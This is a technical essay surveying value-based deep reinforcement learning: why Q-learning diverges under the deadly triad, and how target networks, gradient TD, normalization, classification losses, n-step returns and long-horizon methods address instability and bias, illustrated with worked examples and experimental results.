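In 1995, Leemon Baird built a six-state example in which Q-learning's weights grow without limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses it to explain why TD-Gammon succeeded. TD-Gammon bootstrapped with a network, but it learned on-policy, from games played by the policy it was evaluating. The survey adds that any two parts of the triad are safe together, which is true for linear formulas like the one above. However, *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) points out that a nonlinear network can make TD learning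 unstable even without off-policy data.

### How often Atari agents diverge

Surprisingly, DQN works despite the dangers of the triad. Van Hasselt and colleagues found a hint of why in the two-state example. They gave the learner a second adjustable weight, u, so that the estimates became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). When they updated both states equally, the estimates at first grew as before, but then fell and converged to zero.

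To see what happens in real games, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with four kinds of target, three lengths of return, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling from the replay memory. They ran each of the 336 combinations three times on each of 57 Atari games, for about 20 million frames per run. They clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. They used the term "soft divergence" for any run in which an estimate exceeded that bound.

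Plain Q-learning, which computes its targets with the network being trained, diverged in this sense in 61% of runs. Estimates often rose above a million but typically fell back below 100 later, as in the example with two weights. None became infinite.

The four targets differed in which network chose the next action and which evaluated it. "Inverse double" Q-learning swaps the two networks' roles in Double DQN, so the current network evaluates the action. This reduces overestimation, but the target can still change with every update, and 33% of these runs diverged, compared with only about 10% for Double DQN. So both the overestimation caused by taking a maximum and the moving target contribute to divergence.

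The other settings changed the strength of each part of the triad. These are the shares of plain Q-learning runs that diverged:

| Part of the triad | Change | Runs that diverged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrapping | from 1-step to 10-step returns | 94% → 21% |
| Function approximation | from small to larger networks | 53% → 67% |
| Off-policy learning | from uniform to strongly prioritized replay | 52% → 77% |

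Prioritized replay draws transitions with large TD errors more often, which pushes the training data further from what the current policy would experience. At the strongest setting in these experiments, a transition with an error of 4 was 16 times as likely to be drawn as one with an error of 1. Even Double DQN became less stable with prioritized replay, diverging in 23% of runs instead of 2%.

In experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, larger networks diverged more often but played better. This surprised them because they had expected larger networks to behave more like tables, with less interference between states. The best setting overall used a large network, 10-step returns, uniform replay and, unexpectedly, plain Q-learning targets.

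Runs with unrealistic values generally scored worse, but in some the values reached about 1,000 and the agent still played fairly well, presumably because the values still ranked the actions roughly correctly. The bound of 100 is lenient because achievable returns are usually far lower. An estimate of 90 where the true value is 5 would not count as divergence. The runs were also a tenth as long as a standard Atari run, so they can't show what happens later in training.

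### What target networks can and can't guarantee

A target network slows the growth in the two-state example but doesn't stop it. Suppose the learner copies w after every 100 updates of s₁. Between copies, the target stays at 1.98 times the last copied weight, and w almost reaches it. After 100 updates, w is 1.98, compared with 11,500 without a target network. But w nearly doubles with each further 100 updates, and after 1,000 updates it is about 930.

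*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proved that a target network can guarantee convergence if the learner also uses ridge regularization, which pulls the weights towards zero. In the example, regularization of strength η makes w settle between copies at 1.98/(1 + η) times the old weight. With η = 1, the factor is 0.99, so w shrinks at every copy.

The pull also distorts correct estimates. If the target for s₁ were a fixed 10, the same regularization would make the estimate settle at 5. Zhang and colleagues' method therefore converges to a regularized solution rather than the usual one. They can bound the regularized solution's error, whereas the usual solution can be arbitrarily far from the true values when the data come from a very different policy. Their proof covers linear formulas and requires limits on the size of the weights, though these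 limits can be loose enough that they rarely take effect.

*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) extended the theory to neural networks trained on off-policy data, and found that the benefit of a target network depends on the step size. If the step size shrinks towards zero, as in the classical proofs for Q-learning, copying the weights periodically does not affect whether learning eventually converges. If the step size stays constant, as it often does in practice, a target network can make an unstable method converge, provided the designer chooses the copying interval well and adds suitable regularization.

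Fellows and colleagues also suggest viewing each round of training between copies as one large update to the target network's weights. On this view, the algorithm is optimizing the target network, and the current network is used only to compute the target network's next update.

### Following the true gradient

Ordinary TD learning treats the target as a constant, so its updates do not follow the gradient of any single error function. It therefore lacks gradient descent's guarantee that small enough steps reduce the loss. Baird proposed differentiating the target as well. In the two-state example, this minimizes (1.98w − w)², which can only push w towards zero.

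The difficulty comes when the next state is random. Suppose a state is worth 5 because it leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and 10, with no reward and no discounting. Even when all three estimates are correct, the TD error is −5 half the time and +5 the other half. It averages zero, but its square averages 25. A learner that minimizes the squared error will therefore pull the correct estimates of 0 and 10 towards each other. Avoiding this takes two independent samples of the next state from the same starting state, which usually requires a simulator.

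Gradient TD methods, which Sutton and others introduced in 2009, need only one sample. They train a second function, h(s), to predict the average TD error in each state. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, give the update for one such method, TDC, as

w ← w + α[ δ∇V(s) − γh(s)∇V(s′) ]

where δ is the TD error. The first term is the ordinary TD update, and the second corrects for its effect on the next state's value. In the random example, h(s) learns that the average error is zero, so the correction leaves the estimates of 0 and 10 alone. In the two-state example, h(s₁) learns the error of 0.98w. The update then becomes

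w ← w + 0.1 × (0.98w − 0.99 × 0.98w × 2) ≈ 0.904w

and w shrinks, even though the learner still updates only s₁.

Despite these guarantees, deep reinforcement learning has rarely used gradient TD methods. An early version for neural networks needed second derivatives. A 2022 version removed that requirement but worked only with one-step targets, which spread information about rewards slowly. Elelimy and colleagues extended it to targets that mix returns of different lengths. When they built it into PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, the combination did significantly better than ordinary PPO on two of four simulated robots and about as well on the other two. Another version, which learns from each transition as it arrives, beat StreamQ, a recent method for the same setting, in every game of MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games.

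Convergence alone does not ensure good estimates. According to *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody has yet proved that gradient TD methods find the best solution a neural network can represent. Convergence can also be slow. In tests on Baird's example reported in *R-GTD* (2026), the average distance from the correct weights at the end of training was 1.58 for GTD2, a standard gradient TD method, and 0.73 for the best version of the paper's new method.

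### Training without a target network

The two-state example diverges because the feature for s₂ is twice as large as the feature for s₁, so each update raises the target more than it raises the estimate. If both features had size 1, an update of s₁ would multiply w by 1 + 0.1 × (0.99 − 1) = 0.999, and w would shrink. With only one feature, the two states would then be indistinguishable, but a network describes each state with hundreds of features, so it can limit their overall size and still distinguish the states by the features' proportions.

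For each input, layer normalization subtracts the average of a layer's outputs and divides by their spread. Gallici and colleagues proved that this bounds the instability from off-policy data, whichever policy gathered the data. The instability from the network's nonlinearity shrinks as the layer gets wider. Some off-policy instability can remain, but a small penalty on the size of the last layer's weights removes it. TD learning then converges without a target network or a replay memory if the layer is wide enough.

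On Baird's example, their method converged where versions without normalization failed. Most of the benefit came from layer normalization, and pulling the weights towards zero made little difference by itself.

They then built PQN, a version of Q-learning that plays many copies of a game in parallel and trains on the latest transitions from all of them. It has no target network or large replay memory. On Atari it matched the median score of Rainbow, the earlier DQN variant, in a few hours per game instead of about three days, though it needed somewhat more frames. It reached human level in 40 of the 57 games and did worst in games that require a lot of exploration. Adding a replay memory of a million transitions did not change its final performance but made training about six times slower.

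These results don't show that normalization alone makes the triad harmless in Atari. PQN learns from data collected by its current policy with some random actions, which is much closer to on-policy learning than sampling from a large replay memory is. Its targets also use several observed rewards before relying fully on an estimate, and it did much worse with one-step targets. Still, removing layer normalization clearly hurt performance in a test on ten games.

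### The two meanings of TD error

A network's updates can also have a different effect from the one that the TD error suggests. Sutton's original 1988 paper described the TD error both as the target minus the current estimate and as the difference between successive predictions. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, turn these descriptions into separate definitions:

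explicit TD error = target − old estimate

implicit TD error = (new estimate − old estimate)/α

In a table, the implicit and explicit errors are always equal, because the update moves the estimate by exactly α times the explicit error. With a linear formula, the implicit error equals the explicit error multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector. When the learner updates s₂ in the two-state example, the explicit error is −0.02w, but the estimate moves by α × −0.08w, four times as far as it would in a table. No such simple formula relates the two errors in a nonlinear network. Training on a batch is another source of difference, because each transition's update also moves the estimates for the others.

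Rojas and Lee measured the gap using DQN on Breakout. It was larger for a network with 6.7 million weights than for one with 0.4 million, and it shrank as learning stabilized.

This matters most for algorithms that use the TD error to calculate something else. Some methods for tasks without an end, including a form of reward centring, use it to continually estimate the average reward. The proofs that this works when values are stored in a table rely on the implicit error, but programmers usually use the explicit one. In Breakout, the explicit error could make the estimate diverge, and because the estimate is part of every target, its errors fed back into the values. The estimate was much more stable with the implicit error. In Pong, reward centring was stable with either error but scored higher with the implicit one. Rojas and Lee tested each algorithm on only one task, so it is unclear how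 general the benefit is.

### Why a bigger network can do worse

The largest network in the 2018 study had only two convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have improved results by making networks thousands of times larger, but this often fails for value networks. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists overfitting, unstable training and loss of plasticity as the usual causes. Value networks particularly need plasticity, the ability to keep learning, because their targets keep changing.

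Several recent remedies restrict how a large network can change or what its layers can produce. Low-rank adaptation, for example, limits each weight update to a few directions. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that layer normalization was the most important design feature for critics with about 3 million weights, but was not enough for larger ones. The most stable results came from combining a better design with sparse training, which uses only some of the network's connections and changes which ones during training.

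Transformers, the type of network behind language models, use a mechanism called attention to weight each part of the input. In large value networks, attention can collapse onto very few parts. *TQL* (2026) adds a control that keeps attention spread out. With this control, average performance over 25 tasks improved as networks grew, while earlier methods got worse.

### Learning values by classification

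Another remedy is to replace the squared error with a classification loss. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) train the network to predict which range of values the target falls in, much as an image classifier predicts a photograph's category.

The designer divides the range of possible values into bins, say one for each whole number. For each action, the network produces a score for every bin, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The action's estimated value is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. If the network gives 60% to bin 4 and 40% to bin 5, the estimate is 4.4.

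The program calculates the target in the usual way and converts it into probabilities too. In the Breakout example from earlier, the target was 5.148. Putting all the probability on bin 5 would lose the 0.148, and such errors would build up through bootstrapping. The "two-hot" method avoids this by dividing the probability between the two nearest bins. HL-Gauss, the method that worked best, centres a bell curve on the target and gives each bin the area under its part of the curve. With the width that Farebrother and colleagues recommend, the two methods give:

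| Bin | Two-hot | HL-Gauss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0% | 1% |
| 4 | 0% | 18% |
| 5 | 85% | 49% |
| 6 | 15% | 28% |
| 7 | 0% | 3% |

Both sets of probabilities average 5.148 before rounding. The network then learns by reducing the cross-entropy,

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log p̂ᵢ

where pᵢ is the target probability for bin i and p̂ᵢ is the network's. The loss is lowest when the two match. Its gradient with respect to each bin's score is p̂ᵢ − pᵢ, which always lies between −1 and 1, so even a wildly wrong estimate can't produce a huge error signal. The target contains just as much guesswork as before.

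On 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss clearly beat the squared error but two-hot did worse than it, so dividing values into bins doesn't guarantee an improvement. Using softmax with the squared error didn't help either, which suggests that the benefit comes from combining the cross-entropy loss with spreading the probability over neighbouring bins.

The advantage of HL-Gauss over the squared error was greatest in large networks. When Farebrother and colleagues trained one agent on 63 variants of Asteroids, performance with the squared error fell sharply as the network grew to 44 million weights, but with HL-Gauss it rose slightly. When a single network learned 40 Atari games from recorded play, scores with the squared error stopped improving at a moderate network size, while scores with HL-Gauss improved up to 80 million weights, where they were about 45% above the best earlier result. On a simulated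 robot that picks up kitchen objects, a transformer's peak success rate was 67% higher with HL-Gauss.

Classification helps partly because it is less affected by noise. The Atari tests normally included "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. When Farebrother and colleagues turned this off, making the games deterministic, HL-Gauss did no better than the squared error. When they added random noise to recorded rewards, HL-Gauss lost less performance than the squared error did.

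### Can small experiments predict large ones?

Researchers who train language models use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict the results of much larger ones. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) showed that value learning, which had seemed too erratic for this, can also be predictable if the designer adjusts the training settings along with the scale.

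They studied the updates-to-data ratio, σ, which is the number of training updates per new transition. A higher ratio gets more out of each transition but takes more computation. If doubling the ratio cut the transitions needed from 1 million to 800,000, for example, the number of updates would still rise from 1 million to 1.6 million. Their formula for the amount of data needed to reach a given score is

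D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)ᵅ

where D_min, α and β are constants fitted to small runs (α here is not the step size). However many updates the agent makes, it needs more than D_min transitions. The formula also predicted the data needed at higher ratios than those used to fit it. It works only if the batch size, the number of transitions in each update, and the step size fall as σ rises. Rybkin and colleagues tested it with three off-policy methods on simulated robots and similar control tasks, and kept the network size constant.

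In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained critics of different sizes, from 256 to 4,096 units per layer, and measured the TD error on both training transitions and a held-out set. Larger batches lowered the training error at every size, but in small networks they often raised the held-out error, an effect Fu and colleagues call TD-overfitting.

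Larger networks are usually more prone to ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training data, but here the small networks did worse. Fu and colleagues argue that a small network can't keep its estimates for different situations separate, so fitting the targets for one set of transitions makes the estimates for others less accurate. The next targets are then computed from those estimates. Large batches make this worse because they fit the network more accurately to bad targets.

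To test this, they trained a second, "passive" critic to fit the main network's targets without influencing them. When the main network was small, the passive critic had high held-out error even when it was much larger. When the main network was large, even a small passive critic fit the targets well. So the problem came mainly from the quality of the targets, which supports using a larger network to produce them.

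Large networks can therefore use larger batches. Fu and colleagues' formula for the best batch size was off by 49% on average, but this did little harm because many batch sizes work about equally well. Batches between half and two-thirds of the recommended size needed about 22% more data. Their formula for the total data needed was off by 10% on the settings used to fit it and by 18% on larger ones. Using extra computation only for more updates took 26% more data than dividing it between updates and network size according to the formula. Using it only for a larger network took 11% more.

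All of these tests used critics with built-in normalization and simulated robots from two existing benchmarks. They don't show that the same formulas hold for Atari, other tasks that require learning from images, or language. As with DQN's training error, a low held-out error doesn't prove that the estimates are right.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested an actor-critic method on Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game in which the player explores and makes tools. The method trains on data from its current policy, so it avoids the off-policy part of the triad. The best network size grew by a factor of about 2.7 for every tenfold increase in computation. Average scores were hard to predict, so the researchers compared the agents' scores on the same levels and gave each agent a relative rating, as in chess.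 These ratings rose steadily with computation, and formulas fitted to smaller runs remained accurate for runs up to 100 times larger. The largest run set a new record on Craftax, at 54.0% of the maximum score.

Within that overall trend, the best network size for Craftax did not always grow with computation. Zheng and colleagues connect this to ray interference, in which learning one skill delays progress on others because the agent's current abilities determine what data it collects. They argue there is no reason to expect a scaling law in every environment.

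## How much of the target should be observed reward?

Normalization, larger networks and classification losses change how a network learns from its targets. A designer can also change the targets themselves by including more observed rewards before adding the network's own estimate. The options range from one-step targets through n-step returns to Monte Carlo returns, and the λ-return is a weighted average of them all.

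### Noise and bias

A Monte Carlo return is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the value of the policy that produced it, so the average over enough episodes approaches the true value. A bootstrapped target is less noisy but includes any error in the network's estimate.

Suppose every reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, γ = 0.99, and all the network's estimates are 5 too high. An n-step target multiplies the error in the estimate by γⁿ, while the variance of the target's noise is 1 + γ² + … + γ²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾.

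| Target | Bias | Noise in one target | Noise in the average of 100 targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step | 4.95 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 10-step | 4.52 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 100-step | 1.83 | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| Monte Carlo, very long episode | 0 | 7.1 | 0.71 |

With only one target to learn from, the one-step target is safer because it will be off by about 5, compared with about 7 for the Monte Carlo return. With 100 targets for the same state, the Monte Carlo average is off by about 0.7, while the one-step average is still off by 4.95, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. This bias shrinks as the estimates improve during training, and short returns lose their main disadvantage. The best n therefore depends on the task, the amount of data and the stage of training.

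### The λ-return

The λ-return avoids choosing a single n by averaging returns of every length. For λ between 0 and 1, the one-step return gets a weight of 1 − λ, and each longer return gets λ times the weight of the one before. If k rewards remain in the episode, the Monte Carlo return gets the rest of the weight, λᵏ⁻¹. The λ-return equals the one-step target when λ is 0 and the Monte Carlo return when λ is 1. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton credit TD(λ), the 1988 algorithm behind this idea, with unifying one-step learning and Monte Carlo estimation.

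The earlier three-state chain has rewards of 0, 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9. If the current estimates are 0.5 for s₂ and 0.8 for s₃, then from s₁ the one-step return is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the two-step return is 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648, and the Monte Carlo return is 0.81, the true value. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the λ-return is about 0.59.

A program doesn't have to compute every return separately. It can work backwards from the end of the episode with

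Gₜ^λ = rₜ + γ[ (1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁^λ ]

At every step, this formula gives the network's estimate of the future a weight of 1 − λ and what happened next a weight of λ. In a long episode, the returns in the mixture have an average length of 1/(1 − λ) steps, which is 10 for λ = 0.9 and 20 for λ = 0.95. Many policy-gradient methods estimate the advantage by subtracting V(sₜ) from the λ-return. People who train language models choose λ for different reasons.

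### How a small bias accumulates

The table above took the network's error as given. Bootstrapping can also create error, because each target passes its bias on to the next one. Suppose that every target is too high by b even when the estimate at its end is correct, perhaps because the target takes a maximum over noisy values. If all the estimates are off by e, an n-step target is off by b + γⁿe. The estimates stop moving when e = b + γⁿe, which gives

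e = b/(1 − γⁿ)

With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the estimates settle at these errors:

| n | Final error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 64 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.16 |

With γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.1 per target becomes an error of 10 with one-step targets, and ten-step targets reduce that error by almost nine-tenths. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) finds the same dependence on 1/(1 − γⁿ) and notes that the improvement can approach a factor of n when γ is close to 1.

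The formula assumes that every update adds new bias. An error in the starting values isn't enough, because in a table each round of exact updates multiplies that error by at most γ, so it shrinks toward zero. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a set of blog notes from 2026, explains that a network may be unable to represent the updated values exactly. Fitting the nearest values it can represent may then add a new error at every update.

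The formula also assumes that b stays the same as n grows. In replayed data it often doesn't.

### Rewards from an older policy

Suppose an agent made a good move, which led to a state worth 10, and then blundered into a state worth 2. Neither move earned any reward. The agent has since learned not to blunder. If it replays the good move with γ = 0.99, the one-step target is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, which is right. The two-step target is only 0.99² × 2 ≈ 1.96, because it includes the old blunder. Both rewards in the two-step target were actually observed, but they reflect how the old policy played.

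Importance sampling, the correction from the first section, weights each recorded continuation by π(a|s)/μ(a|s), where π is the current policy and μ the old one. If the old policy blundered half the time and the current one does so 5% of the time, blunders get a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and good replies a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. This removes the bias, but the weights multiply along the return, which makes the estimate extremely noisy. With ten such decisions, only one episode in 1,024 from the old policy contains nothing but good replies, and it gets a weight of 1.9¹⁰, or about 613.

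Retrace, a method from 2016, limits the noise by capping each weight at 1. Its target is

Gₜ = rₜ + γ[ Σₐ π(a|sₜ₊₁)Q(sₜ₊₁,a) + c( Gₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) ) ]

where c is the smaller of 1 and the importance weight. The sum is the network's estimate of the next state under the current policy. The last term corrects this estimate by the difference between what followed the recorded action and what the network predicted for it. After the blunder c is 0.1, so only a tenth of that difference counts. V-trace, which IMPALA uses, caps its weights in a similar way. Tree Backup, an older method, uses π(a|s) itself as the weight and so doesn't need to know what the old policy was.

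All three methods rely more on the network's estimates as the current policy moves away from the recorded actions. That can be costly. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton compared corrected and uncorrected targets on mountain car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and every step costs 1. These are average returns over 500 episodes, for 100 runs of each method:

| Method | n = 1 | n = 20 |
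| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning, uncorrected | −351 | −154 |
| Sarsa, uncorrected | −309 | −157 |
| Retrace | −315 | −236 |
| Tree Backup | −315 | −243 |

Every method improved with longer returns, and the two without any correction improved most. The difference was mainly in learning speed. Over the last 50 episodes, all four methods with n = 20 took between 128 and 138 steps. Full importance sampling helped in the first 50 episodes but did badly overall, lowering one-step Sarsa's average from −309 to −829.

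Retrace and Tree Backup were also more sensitive to how often the target network was updated. When Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton copied the weights every 2,000 steps instead of every 500, 20-step Retrace fell from −193 to −311, while uncorrected Q-learning fell only from −152 to −161. They suggest that an outdated copy does more harm to methods that take more estimates from it. But mountain car has only two state variables, and a long uncorrected return may do more harm in tasks where a single old mistake ruins everything after it.

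### The final result as the target

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is at the Monte Carlo end of the scale. Its network takes in a position and puts out a probability for each move and a value v. The value is trained towards z, the final result of the game for the player to move, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The loss for the value is

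(z − v)²

This target contains no estimates. The network's values still affect the data, because AlphaZero uses them to search ahead through possible moves before it picks one.

The result of a game is a noisy label for its positions. If White plays well for 40 moves and then loses through a blunder, every position with White to move gets −1, including the good ones. For a position that White wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, the true value is 0.2, but each game gives a label of 1 or −1. The average of 100 games would still be off by about 0.1. Self-play compensates with very large numbers of games, which are easy to produce, and the network averages over similar positions. The games also come from recent versions of the program, so the results aren't badly out of date.

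MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of the game instead of using the rules to look ahead. On board games it also trains its values on the final result. On Atari it adds up ten observed rewards and then bootstraps:

y = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ⁹rₜ₊₉ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

Here ν is the value that the program's search gave to the state ten decisions later. An Atari game can last thousands of decisions and gives points along the way, so a return computed to the end of the game would arrive late and be very noisy. A board game gives only one reward, at the end, so ten-step targets would contain no observed reward for most of the game.

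### A billion transitions

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice matters when data is plentiful. They used four simulated robot tasks from the OGBench benchmark. In one, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. In two others, a robot arm solves a "Lights Out" puzzle by pressing buttons, on grids of 4 × 5 and 4 × 6. In the last, the arm rearranges eight cubes. The agent has to reach a given goal in as few steps as possible, which can take more than a thousand steps.

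The agents learned offline, from up to a billion transitions, 1,000 times the usual amount. Scripts produced the data by walking to random places, pressing random buttons and moving random cubes. To rule out other explanations for failure, Park and colleagues gave the agents exact positions instead of images and dropped goals that were too different from the data. They also checked that the same methods could solve the tasks with fewer objects.

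The first experiments used four standard methods. Two, IQL and SAC+BC, use one-step targets. CRL learns from Monte Carlo data, and flow BC only imitates the recorded actions. None solved all four tasks with a billion transitions, and none ever solved the cube task. In the maze, CRL reached 84% with 10 million transitions, compared with 25% for SAC+BC.

Then they changed SAC+BC to use 25-step or 50-step returns, depending on the task, and kept the same network. They also built a new method, SHARSA, which chooses a subgoal some steps ahead, learns values from n-step returns, and leaves a second policy to reach the subgoal. These are the success rates on the 4 × 5 puzzle:

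| Transitions | SAC+BC, one-step | SAC+BC, 25-step | SHARSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 19% | 40% | 95% |
| 100 million | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 96% |

The one-step agent solved the easiest of the five test puzzles and hardly anything else, however much data it had. But with a million transitions it did better than the agent with longer returns, so longer returns needed more data before they helped.

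Park and colleagues tried many other remedies on the one-step agent. Enlarging the network to 591 million weights, 35 times its original size, improved some results, but performance often levelled off or got worse. Ten critics did about as well as two. Training five times as long clearly helped only in the maze. In early tests, HL-Gauss, the classification loss that had helped large networks on Atari, made no significant difference.

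### The combination lock

To test whether accumulated bias was responsible, Park and colleagues built a much simpler task, a combination lock with H states in a row and two actions. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal, and there is no discounting. They trained DQN with one-step and 64-step targets on locks with 256 to 4,096 states.

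The two learners had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and its success rate fell faster as the lock got longer. Within a lock, its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, smaller step sizes and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

A small TD error only means that neighbouring estimates agree. If each one-step target is 0.01 too high, every TD error can still look small, but over 4,096 steps the bias adds up to about 41. With 64-step targets, the same bias is added only 64 times and comes to 0.64. Such errors are most harmful at the start of the lock, because a wrong action in the first state wastes only one step, so the values of the two actions there differ by just 1 out of about 4,000.

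The data favoured the 64-step learner in one respect. Each recorded stretch contained either 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones, so a return that began with a right action never included a later mistake by the policy that collected the data. The one-step learner got a uniform sample of single transitions, which suited it better than the long stretches did. The test therefore isolates the accumulation of error, but it leaves out the main drawback of long returns, which is that they can include later mistakes.

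### Does Q-learning scale to long tasks?

Seohong Park, the study's lead author, argues more broadly in the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that current Q-learning can't be scaled up to tasks that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Park distinguishes learning these harder tasks from learning a larger number of tasks. The labels in Q-learning are biased, unlike those a language model uses to learn next-word prediction, and the bias builds up over the length of the task, so more data and larger networks don't remove it. Park thinks this is also why people rarely use discount factors above 0.999.

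Park's essay also cites large-scale successes of reinforcement learning. AlphaZero, and MuZero on board games, learned without TD targets. OpenAI Five, which beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2, used an on-policy policy-gradient method, as does most reinforcement learning for language models. Park asks readers for examples of one-step off-policy learning succeeding at that scale.

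I think the track record is the weaker half of the argument.

Fresh data is easy to collect in board games, in Dota 2 and for language models, as Park acknowledges, so researchers there had little reason to reuse old data. Bootstrapping has also had successes. TD-Gammon used it to become a very strong backgammon player, MuZero uses it on Atari, and Atari agents with replay memories have used it to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. These are only partial counterexamples, because TD-Gammon learned on-policy and many of the strongest Atari agents put several observed rewards into each target. A discount factor of 0.99 also gives little weight to rewards much more than 100 decisions ahead.

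The study leaves room for other explanations. On the cube task, longer returns didn't help, and SAC+BC stayed at 0% with every amount of data. A method that only imitated the recorded behaviour, but split the task into choosing subgoals and reaching them, got 27%. Value errors can't be the whole problem there, and Park and colleagues argue that long tasks also make the policy harder to learn. The agents also trained offline, so they could never try an overrated action and find out that it was bad.

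A permanent error is also hard to distinguish from slow learning. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability* reports larger errors on a chain of 32 states than on a chain of two, with a network big enough to represent the true values almost exactly. But it used a single run of 10,000 steps for each chain, and a reward needs many more rounds of updates to spread through the longer one. Park and colleagues concede that one-step DQN might solve long locks with a much larger network and a very small step size, but claim that this would take an impractical amount of computation.

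### Longer returns without the old mistakes

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to keep the advantage of long returns without letting what an old policy did next bias an action's estimated value. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) gives the critic a sequence of h actions and trains it to estimate the value of carrying out all of them. In the earlier example, the critic would give 1.96 to "good move, then blunder" and a separate value to "good move, then good reply". The observed rewards come from exactly the actions being evaluated, so the off-policy bias disappears.

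But an agent that commits to a sequence of actions can't react to what happens partway through. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) reduces this problem by having the policy choose only the first part of a sequence, while the critic still evaluates longer sequences.

Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, keep the one-step target and use the longer return as a check on it. Playing perfectly from now on can't be worse, on average, than following the recorded actions for a while and playing perfectly after that. So for any recorded stretch from step i to step j,

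Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + … + γʲ⁻ⁱ⁻¹rⱼ₋₁ + γʲ⁻ⁱ maxₐ Q(sⱼ,a)

The loss includes a penalty only when the estimates break this rule. If an action has an estimate of 3, but the recorded discounted rewards over the next five steps total 4 and the state reached is worth 2, the right-hand side is 4 + 0.95 × 2 = 5.9 and training raises the estimate. After the blunder, the right-hand side is only 1.96, below the estimate of 9.9, so this penalty does not apply. A matching penalty lowers a later estimate that is too high to be consistent with an earlier one.

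In the giant humanoid maze, this method worked well with stretches of 64 steps, while ordinary n-step learning got worse as n grew. Park and colleagues had found 50-step returns very helpful in the same maze, so the effect of a long return depends on the rest of the agent and its data. The rule holds only on average. If the environment is random, a lucky recording can wrongly raise an estimate, a bias that Abraham and colleagues acknowledge.

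### Divide and conquer

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, replace the step-by-step chain altogether. Their method is for tasks where the agent has to reach a goal g as quickly as possible. If the shortest route from s takes d steps and nothing is random, the value is V(s,g) = γᵈ. A route through some state w in between can't be shorter than the shortest route, so

V(s,g) ≥ V(s,w) × V(w,g)

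with equality when w lies on a shortest route. The method uses the product on the right as its target. Two 50-step routes make a 100-step route, two of those make a 200-step route, and so on. Ideally, 12 rounds of doubling are enough for a route of 4,000 steps, while one-step learning needs thousands of rounds.

Taking the maximum over every possible w would pick out overestimated values. Transitive RL therefore considers only states that lie between s and g in the same recording, and it leans towards the larger products instead of taking the largest. With a billion transitions, the success rates were:

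| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| 4 × 5 puzzle | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| 4 × 6 puzzle | 13% | 37% | 51% |

It also matched the best n-step method on each task without anyone having to tune n.

Fewer rounds don't guarantee smaller errors, because each product contains the errors of both its parts. Joining eight single steps takes three rounds but seven joins. If every join makes the value 1% too high, the result is about 7% too high, the same as after seven one-step updates with that bias. The advantage must come partly from something else, perhaps accurate values for short routes, which the method emphasizes in training. The target contains almost no observed reward, since everything in it is an estimate except single recorded steps, which have a known value of γ.

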